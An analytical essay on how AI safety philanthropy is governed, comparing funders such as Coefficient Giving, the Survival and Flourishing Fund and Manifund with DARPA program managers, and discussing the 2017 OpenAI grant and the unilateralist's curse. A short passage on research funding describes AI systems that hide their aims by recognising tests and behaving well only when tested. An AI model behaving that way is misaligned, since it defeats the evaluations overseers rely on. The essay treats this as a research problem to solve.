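The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, collects many people's judgments without requiring them to agree. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes the process used in 2025. Twelve "recommenders" estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation that applied. One of them might value a group's first $100,000 very highly, because it would pay for a first researcher, and the next $100,000 much less. The recommenders discussed and revised their estimates. Tallinn stated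 how much he valued deferring to each recommender, software simulated the results of delegating money to them in different ways, and he made the final adjustments.

The round recommended $34.33 million in grants, about $29 million of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). One of the recommenders was imaginary and used the average of everyone's estimates. FAR AI, a research non-profit, received $676,000 of its $919,000 from this recommender. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, received nothing from it and $46,000 from the six recommenders on the main panel, but three recommenders on a separate panel gave it $1.56 million.

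A strict ranking by average score would probably have given the institute far less. The fund shows that a process can let a few enthusiasts support something most of their colleagues would not, which weakens Karnofsky's objection to processes. Nobody has shown that the enthusiasts' choices turn out better than those with the highest average scores.

The Long-Term Future Fund is more conventional, with a committee of fund managers that considers applications. It makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mainly to individuals and new projects. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* argues that the fund's managers, like Open Philanthropy's program officers, each handle hundreds of grants and are often too busy to advise recipients, whereas a regrantor can act as a mentor.

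The sums in the table come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, and several are estimates.

| Funder | Who decides | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A grantmaker recommends and senior leaders approve | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders' estimates, with final adjustments by the donor | $35 million | $30 million |
| Manifund | Individual regrantors, for about a third of the money | $6 million | $6 million |
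| Long-Term Future Fund | A committee of fund managers | No recent report | About $3 million |

The Long-Term Future Fund used to pay out more, but it is in a transition that may delay grants. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, plans to give $20 million using the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, with four rounds a year. Manifund's regrantors have the most individual freedom, but they control a tiny part of the field's money. Most of the field's money passes through an organisation whose leaders approve nearly every grant.

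### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab less than two years old. Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) reports that OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and that Open Philanthropy replied with this broader proposal.

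Open Philanthropy saw the money as secondary to a close partnership with the laboratory, which might let it encourage safety research there, learn how the field worked and meet its best researchers. It thought that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, a leading laboratory would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking" about the grant's size.

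It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers, though it did not specify which ones, when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories of the kind it wanted to work with.

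Karnofsky had predicted that this sort of grant would look bad to outsiders. The 50/40/10 rule offered little protection here, because it relied on senior leaders to question program officers, and one of the two people who normally approved grants was going to join the recipient's board.

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, but it is much less clear whether the partnership did any good. The forum discussion *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* quotes a later interview in which Karnofsky said the board seat was meant to help with governance "at a crucial early time". He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world overall. A commenter on Coefficient's recruitment post called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for public reflection on what had gone wrong.

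OpenAI's later conduct cannot settle this either way. OpenAI had other large sources of money and might have grown just as fast without the $30 million grant. If so, the grant did little harm, and the question is whether having Karnofsky on the board changed anything. The first question on Open Philanthropy's own follow-up list was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

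But if the grant did help OpenAI grow, and its growth made AI more dangerous, the harm could be much greater than the loss of $30 million. Karnofsky advises funders to consider how much damage a misguided project could do, and in AI safety that advice deserves as much weight as his advice about successes.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now requires grantmakers to list relatives, partners, close friends and former employers who might be connected to their grants. Its lawyers can call for an independent reviewer or remove the grantmaker from the grant. It also discourages staff from joining recipients' boards. But Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says the organization stopped publishing such relationships by default in August 2017, partly to protect the privacy of staff and recipients. Outsiders know about the ties behind the OpenAI grant because the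 grant was announced a few months before that change. They would probably find it harder to question a similar grant today.

### Critics and replies

A commenter on Coefficient's recruitment post challenged the idea that grantmaking needs rare experts. The commenter, who has sometimes served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, pointed out that the fund recruits people for a month or two and moves millions of dollars on common-sense grounds. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do the same and spend its money faster, and if it doesn't, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

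The post's author replied that good organisations can still lack money for other reasons. Some want to depend less on Coefficient, and others could put more money to use, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Coefficient also has private information that makes it doubt some of the groups the fund supports. Much of a new grantmaker's time would go into strategy and starting projects, which takes more knowledge than answering applications.

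That last point is persuasive, but it is an argument for expertise in creating projects, and amateurs may still be able to choose among finished proposals. On private information, another commenter noted that if Coefficient knows something important about an applicant, it would be useful to tell the fund. A grantmaker's private knowledge helps the whole field only if other funders hear about it, though sharing it could betray a confidence or spread one grantmaker's unfair impression to all the others.

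Grantmakers' power can also make it harder for them to get honest feedback. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that people laugh at a philanthropist's jokes whether or not they are funny. He thought one of the worst qualities in a program officer was being someone people won't tell the truth to. An applicant who thinks a grantmaker's strategy is mistaken has a reason to keep quiet, particularly when one funder has more than half the money.

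More grantmakers from more varied backgrounds might help. But when the post's author named four colleagues hired early in their careers to show that newcomers could do well, a reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Manifund hopes to find a wider range of projects by using regrantors with different contacts, but it says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies. These regrantors may know which research would be useful inside those companies, but they may also be slower to fund work that would embarrass their employers.

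Manifund defends its reliance on individual regrantors by pointing to its openness. It publishes each grant and often the regrantor's reasons. For example, one regrantor who gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, added that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects, so readers can discount her opinion accordingly. Readers can do this more easily for a $50,000 grant than for a $30 million grant that depends on confidential conversations.

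### Who cites DARPA

DARPA does not appear in any of these arguments. Karnofsky appeals to successful foundations and venture capital, and Manifund compares regrantors to investors who back new companies and to successful forecasters in prediction markets. When Karnofsky discusses government funding, he uses the National Institutes of Health to illustrate a cautious, process-based approach, though DARPA would have been an obvious counterexample.

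Private AI safety funders and their commentators seem to cite DARPA rarely, if at all. Among funders, Britain's ARIA is the clear exception. The private funders' reasoning resembles DARPA's in its tolerance of failure and its trust in well-informed individuals, but none of Karnofsky's premises depends on DARPA's record. Anyone who uses DARPA to support his conclusion is adding a comparison that he did not make.

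## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Premise 4 compares AI safety grantmakers with DARPA's PMs in the positions they hold and the work they fund. The second comparison is easier to check, because Azoulay and colleagues describe the kind of research they think the ARPA model suits.

### Research that suits the model

The research should have measurable goals and involve a young technology with a lot of room to improve. There should also be an obstacle between idea and use, because otherwise companies would probably do the work themselves.

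Engineers often draw a technology's progress as an S-shaped curve, with performance improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. Near the bottom of the curve, a new technology is usually worse than the one it might replace, so investors stay away, and a fairly small sum can show whether it deserves more funding. BEEST, ARPA-E's battery program, is a clear example. It had a target price and funded designs that car makers had little reason to support while nobody knew whether they would work.

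AI safety covers such different problems that it makes little sense to ask whether the whole field meets these conditions. One problem is getting AI to write important software along with a proof that attackers can't take it over, which is roughly what ARIA's Safeguarded AI program now pays for. Another is finding out whether an AI system has hidden aims, meaning that it behaves well during testing but would do something else given the chance.

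### Secure software

The software problem has an agreed test. A small, trusted program can check the proof that the code is secure, and professional hackers can attack the code. People who disagree about most other questions in AI would still agree on whether the hackers got in. A program manager could set milestones for how many lines of code a team has proved secure, at what cost, and how long the code withstands attack. A proof covers only the properties that someone specified, and the hackers are used partly to find what the specification missed.

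Formal methods are decades old, but using AI to write the proofs is new, and proofs of large programs could still take much less work to produce.

Adoption can also be difficult. HACMS worked, but years later DARPA was still trying to get the armed services and their contractors to use its methods. Buyers pay for secure software up front and, if it works, never see the attacks it prevented. Joshua Elliott, the former PM who ran AI programs, told Statecraft that getting a technology into use takes someone willing to knock on a thousand doors. He also helped launch dozens of start-ups from his programs, and thinks start-ups work better for software than for fields like mineral processing, which need far more capital. A funder of secure software could both promote it to potential users and help launch start-ups.

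So this problem meets all three conditions. The main doubt is whether it needs a special funder, because AI companies also want to sell tools that write secure code.

### Hidden aims

AI safety has as clear a mission as DARPA, but there is no agreed way to measure progress. If a system with bad aims can recognise a test, it can pass it just as a system with good aims would, so running more tests of the same kind won't tell them apart.

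As a substitute, a PM could have one team train a system to have a secret aim and other teams compete to discover it. This would produce scores within months, and the teams would probably learn something. But people would have planted those aims, and an aim that developed by accident during training might look quite different. The PM could meet every milestone and still not know whether the teams' methods work on the systems that matter. DARPA had similar trouble with the intermediate targets for its driverless vehicle.

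Elliott told Statecraft that a clear mission helps PMs decide which risks to take. People who worked at HSARPA, the homeland security copy of DARPA, blame much of its failure on not having one. AI safety funders may be better off, since most of them could say what they want to prevent. But they have difficulty judging progress, because two sensible experts can disagree about whether the same result on hidden aims in AI models is progress at all.

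The technology is young. But nobody can plot the S-curve without a measure of performance, so five years of slow progress could mean either that the research is near the bottom of the curve or that it is a dead end.

Adoption also works differently in AI safety. The main users would be the few companies that train the most capable models, so a grantmaker has far fewer organizations to persuade than Elliott did. But DARPA has what he calls "a built-in customer" in the Department of Defense, which has a large budget. A philanthropic funder doesn't buy AI systems in large numbers and can't order a company to change how it trains them. Companies have good commercial reasons to adopt a method that makes their products more dependable, but much weaker ones to adopt a method that might delay a release. A government could require them to use such a method, but the grantmaker doesn't control that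 either.

None of this makes individual judgment a bad way to fund research on hidden aims. If there is no agreed test, a panel doesn't have one either, and its average score may be only an average of guesses. But DARPA's best-known results came from work whose success people could eventually check. With ARPANET, they could see whether the computers exchanged messages. Trusting a grantmaker's judgment about hidden aims extends the precedent to a case in which mistakes may go uncorrected for years.

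The closest match in DARPA's history is probably Licklider's office in the 1960s, which gave good university departments large grants and let them spend much of the money as they liked. It is a much stronger precedent for choosing researchers and leaving them alone than for designing programs around a grantmaker's own ideas.

Many AI safety problems fall between these two. For example, a funder can test safeguards against misuse fairly well by paying people to try to get around them.

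### Three years is a long time in AI

Even a problem with a good test can change before a program ends. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until another model overtook it in February 2024. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026). If every stay lasted seven weeks, the lead would change about 22 times during a three-year program.

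This figure slightly overstates how chaotic the field is. The lead changes often partly because several companies are close together, and a new leader may be only a little better than the old one. A program on secure software wouldn't have to start again every seven weeks.

ARIA's cancelled machine-learning award is better evidence that the speed matters. The winning team was to work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants had to propose technical milestones, which the team and ARIA would agree at the start. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* describes the quarterly reporting as "light touch". By November 2025, before the two years had begun, general AI models had improved so much that ARIA no longer wanted the work.

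ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* gives as one criterion for a program that the result "is unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". A funder of battery research can apply this test once and rely on the answer for a few years, but in AI the answer can change during a call for proposals, because companies are spending billions of dollars on improving the same technology.

Some research stays useful longer than the rest. A tool that depends on one model's particular weaknesses may be useless a year later, but a team of hackers can attack next year's software as readily as this year's. A three-year program therefore makes sense if its goal and its test can stay the same while the methods change. Someone still has to notice when a method is out of date and move the money. Elliott did this when he replaced work that had cost at least $10 million with a language model. He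 could do so because a PM keeps control of a project after choosing it.

### The two jobs compared

Most AI safety grantmakers don't have that control. The table compares a PM with a grantmaker at a large funder, using Coefficient Giving as the main example.

| | DARPA program manager | AI safety grantmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Term limit | A few years | No fixed term in Karnofsky's account, and leaders should defer more as time passes |
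| Agenda | Leaders name broad areas and PMs propose the programs | Donors and leaders choose broad areas and teams decide what those areas need |
| Approval | The director approves the program, and leaders sign off on the choice of teams | Senior leaders approve nearly every grant |
| Management after the award | Site visits, regular meetings and changes to the work | Often light, with money the recipient can use freely |
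| Power to stop work | PMs can move money away from a team, and leaders can end the program | Mostly the power to refuse another grant |
| Rival funders | Other military research offices, civilian agencies and companies | Few, and nearly all of them much smaller |
| Outside accountability | Congress, federal auditors and ethics law | Donors, charity law and public criticism |

DARPA PMs and grantmakers are most alike in how their agendas are set. Windham describes decisions at DARPA as a mixture of top-down and bottom-up, but mostly bottom-up, and the same description would fit Coefficient's AI teams. Both jobs also require leaders' approval, though a PM needs it less often. Once the director has approved an $80 million program and leaders have accepted the teams, the PM can make hundreds of smaller decisions without asking, while a grantmaker has to make a new case to senior leaders for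 almost every grant.

The two kinds of organisation take nearly opposite views of long tenure. DARPA expects program managers to be bold because they will soon leave. Karnofsky hoped that leaders and program officers would understand each other better over the years, and that leaders would defer more as that understanding grew. If DARPA is right about why short terms help, a funder that gives its longest-serving staff the most freedom may be giving it to people who have become cautious or attached to old ideas.

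But a long career makes a grantmaker's judgment easier to check. A DARPA PM who runs two programs leaves before anyone can learn much from the results, whereas a grantmaker who stays for ten years may make several hundred grants. Their employer could compare what they expected with what happened, and would at least notice if they were consistently too hopeful about one kind of project. Longer service could therefore justify more trust, but only if someone records both the expectations and the results.

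The largest difference is the grantmaker's power over grantees. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, writes that Coefficient gives AI safety at least ten times as much as almost any other funder. If it withdraws, often no other funder could become an organisation's main supporter, so one program officer's decision can practically determine whether the organisation survives. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Lewars advises wealthy donors and runs his own fund, and he points out that he would gain if donors followed his advice to spread their money. But his description of the dependence fits the funding figures.

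Researchers whom a DARPA PM turns down can often apply to the Navy, the National Science Foundation or a company. These funders have different goals, so a good idea may still go unfunded, but one PM's mistake is less likely to be the reason. A grantmaker whose applicants have fewer alternatives can therefore do more damage by being wrong than a PM can, even with less formal freedom.

### Choosing projects without managing them

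Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the elements of the ARPA model are complements, and there is a fairly simple reason to expect this of at least the two that matter most here, choosing projects and managing them.

Suppose a PM has $30 million for ten projects that each cost $1 million a year for three years. The PM picks adventurous projects, and after one year seven are clearly failing. Stopping those seven saves $14 million, enough for four new projects. A cautious panel might have picked ten projects of which only two were failing after a year, so stopping them would save $4 million. The power to stop projects is therefore worth much more to someone who takes bigger risks. A funder that hands over all the money at the start saves nothing in either case.

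Real savings are probably smaller. ARPA-E's program directors gave promising teams more time or money more often than they cut a project short, and a failing project is seldom as obvious after one year as it is in an example. But program directors also need to know how the work is going to decide which teams should get extra money, so the same reasoning applies.

AI safety funders that rely on individual grantmakers have mostly let them choose whom to fund without having them manage the work. Karnofsky wrote that once his organisation had decided that a group's plans were sensible, it tended to give money "with no strings attached, in case plans change". This lets the recipient decide whether to change plans, a decision that a DARPA program manager would keep.

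This has some merit in a fast-moving field. A good team will often see before its funder does that a method is out of date, and with unrestricted money it can change course the same day. But the team is less likely to conclude that its whole line of work should end, since its members would lose their jobs. Even Dalrymple, who had no job at stake in ARIA's machine-learning competition, didn't think of stopping the competition until a colleague suggested it.

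Grantmakers would also struggle to manage projects as closely as PMs do. Eight programs were too many even for Elliott, who had a small team of technical advisers. A grantmaker responsible for hundreds of grants can't spend a day with each recipient, and a funder that wanted this would need many more staff or far fewer grants.

If the elements of the ARPA model are complements, discretion is worth less to these funders than it is to DARPA, though they wouldn't necessarily do better with panels. A grantmaker who picks one extraordinary project may justify nine failures that nobody stopped in time. But a funder that adopts only the easiest part of the model to copy can't expect the benefits of the whole. The risk of doing worse is greatest where discretion leads to bolder choices and nobody can end the projects that fail.

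Some grantmakers are moving closer to the DARPA model. When Coefficient's staff identify a gap, recruit a founder and help start a new organisation, they are doing something like program design. They may also get to know the founder well enough to give useful advice later. But they may find it hard to recommend closing an organisation they helped create.

### When failure costs more than the grant

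If the worst outcome of a grant is wasted money, as assumed so far, hits-based giving works well, because a loss can't exceed the cost of the grant while a gain can be many times larger. Start-up investors are in the same position, since they can lose only what they put in.

Suppose a grant costs 1 unit and has a 10 percent chance of producing a benefit worth 50. Its expected value is 0.10 × 50 − 1 = 4, so a funder who could make many such grants should accept that about nine in ten will fail. Now add a 5 percent chance that the project causes harm worth 80. The expected harm is 0.05 × 80 = 4, and the grant's expected value falls to zero.

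The result depends heavily on the chance of harm. At 4 percent the grant is worth 0.8, and at 6 percent it is worth −0.8. Nobody can estimate the chance that an unusual AI safety project will backfire to within a percentage point. A grantmaker who is excited about the possible benefit could easily estimate 2 percent where a sceptic would estimate 8, and the decision depends on who is right.

A safety project can backfire. Research meant to make a model safer may also make it more capable, or help its developer sell it sooner. A team that looks for dangerous abilities may publish something that helps people misuse them. A weak test may reassure people about a system they should worry about. Critics of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI worried more about this kind of harm than about the money.

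DARPA's history also includes serious harm, from the defoliants that ARPA tested for use in Vietnam. But in most of its failures, such as a glider breaking up or a rocket fuel proving too volatile, the agency lost roughly the money it had spent. If harmful failures are more common in AI safety, a DARPA PM's tolerance of failure is a poor guide for a grantmaker.

This creates a problem for the most permissive part of the 50/40/10 rule, which lets leaders defer completely as long as, in Karnofsky's words, "the downside risks are manageable". Leaders who can't see why a project might work will struggle to see how it might go wrong. They can check whether it is legal or embarrassing, but they would need to understand it about as well as the program officer does to judge whether it might speed up something dangerous.

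Close management could help here as well. If a funder could detect half of the harmful cases early enough to stop them, the expected harm in the example would fall from 4 to 2, and the grant would again be worth making. A grantmaker who gives money without conditions and reviews the grant only at renewal is less likely to catch harm in time.

### The unilateralist's curse

The number of people who can approve a project also affects the risk that a harmful one is funded. Suppose five funders each consider the same harmful project, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly supporting it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one supports it is 41 percent.

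Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each of *N* people wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly sees a harmful action as good, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as the group grows.

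In the model, things go wrong because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though the people are neither selfish nor too optimistic on average. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the object was worth. One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

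The model also shows how much more careful a person should be when others could take the same action. If the true values of possible actions and the errors in people's estimates both typically vary by about 1 unit, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. With two people who could act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. In practice, a funder who likes a project should consider what it would mean if every other funder had looked at it and said no.

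The curse also works in reverse. When any one of several people can block a project, the most pessimistic person decides, and the group blocks good projects too often. DARPA is more exposed to this mistake because a program needs approval from both an office head and the agency's director. A PM who is alone in liking a dangerous idea can't start a program on it without the director's agreement. Most of Coefficient's grantmakers also need someone else's agreement to fund an idea.

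Manifund's regrantors are closer to the situation in the model, because each can choose grants without persuading the others. If all 22 considered the same harmful project and each had an independent 10 percent chance of backing it, the chance that at least one did would be 90 percent. In practice, few proposals reach all 22, the regrantors often talk to each other, and a typical grant of $14,000 can't do much alone. But a small first grant can bring a project to the attention of people with more money, as it did for Timaeus, and Manifund hopes for this when the project is good.

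### Whether fewer funders would be safer

Lewars wants AI safety to have more large funders, because a single dominant funder can also support something harmful and has no equal who might talk it out of the idea. This argument is correct but limited. In the example, a single funder still makes the mistake 10 percent of the time, and a committee can misjudge harm too, especially if its members have the same training and friends.

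Lewars also argues that there will probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, which is much safer than having hundreds. But most of the danger comes from the first dozen or so. If fifteen independent funders each have the same 10 percent chance of error, the probability that at least one backs the harmful project is 79 percent.

He is not quite correct to add that none of the remedies in the original paper gives power to a single decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which only the tallest person may decide. In their model it works nearly as well as more complicated methods, because the decision no longer goes to whoever is most enthusiastic. They don't recommend it, since it gives no protection if the tallest person's judgment is poor, and a majority vote does better. With five funders who each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a majority would wrongly support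 a harmful project less than 1 percent of the time.

The other common reply is that rival funders support good projects that others miss. In the forum discussion *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, one commenter argues that although the curse means more funders will support more projects that they shouldn't, a central funder will miss more projects that somebody should support, and that it isn't obvious which mistake is worse.

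A made-up example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a batch of proposals includes five excellent ones, each worth 50 if funded, and a few harmful ones, each worth −80 if funded. Every funder has a 30 percent chance of rejecting an excellent proposal and a 10 percent chance of accepting a harmful one. Their mistakes are independent, and the cost of the grants is small enough to ignore. The last three columns give the expected value of the whole batch.

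| Who decides | Excellent projects funded | No harmful proposals | Two harmful | Five harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 3.5 | 175 | 159 | 135 |
| Any one of five funders | 5.0 | 249 | 184 | 86 |
| A majority of five funders | 4.2 | 209 | 208 | 206 |

When no proposals are harmful, letting any one of the five funders approve a project alone is clearly best, because an excellent project almost always finds someone who likes it. With two harmful proposals, five independent funders still do better than one, but with five harmful proposals they do much worse. A majority vote rejects some good projects but hardly ever funds a bad one, so its result barely changes as the number of harmful proposals rises.

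The vote looks so good partly because the example assumes that most funders recognise an excellent project. Karnofsky argues that the best ideas often look wrong to most experts. If each funder had a 70 percent chance of rejecting a strange but excellent idea, a majority of five would support it only 16 percent of the time, while at least one of the five would support it 83 percent of the time. Individual judgment is therefore much better than a vote at finding good ideas that most people dislike, but much worse at avoiding harmful ones that most people would reject. A funder could let one person decide whether a project is promising and ask several people whether it is dangerous.

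The other doubtful assumption is that funders' errors are independent. AI safety funders read the same papers, ask the same advisers and sometimes follow each other's recommendations. If all five always made the same mistakes, the three rows of the table would be the same. Closely connected funders are therefore less exposed to the curse than the 41 percent figure suggests, but they are also worse at catching each other's errors, which makes a vote among them less useful.

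Funders can reduce the risk by talking to one another, without holding a vote. A participant in *Discussion about AI safety funding FB transcript*, who was deliberately arguing the sceptical side, pointed out that funders can already ask one another about projects they think someone has rejected. The participant was more worried about newly rich entrepreneurs who might fund the field without considering the downsides. Talking helps most when one funder knows something the others don't, for example that an applicant has ignored safety advice before. But Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree after sharing everything they know. Sometimes the information is itself dangerous, and sharing it widely would be a mistake.

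A broader objection seems to come from history. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general agreement, citing a concession in the original paper. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the world might not have been better off if people had always followed the paper's advice to conform, because much progress came from individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it.

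They suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did damage. Past societies may also have been so hostile to unusual ideas that a few people acting alone brought them closer to the right balance. It is hard to say whether AI safety is still like that. In 2016, someone with a strange proposal had very few places to take it. Now the field's largest funder expects to give away $1 billion in a year, so there is less reason to fear that good ideas will get no hearing.
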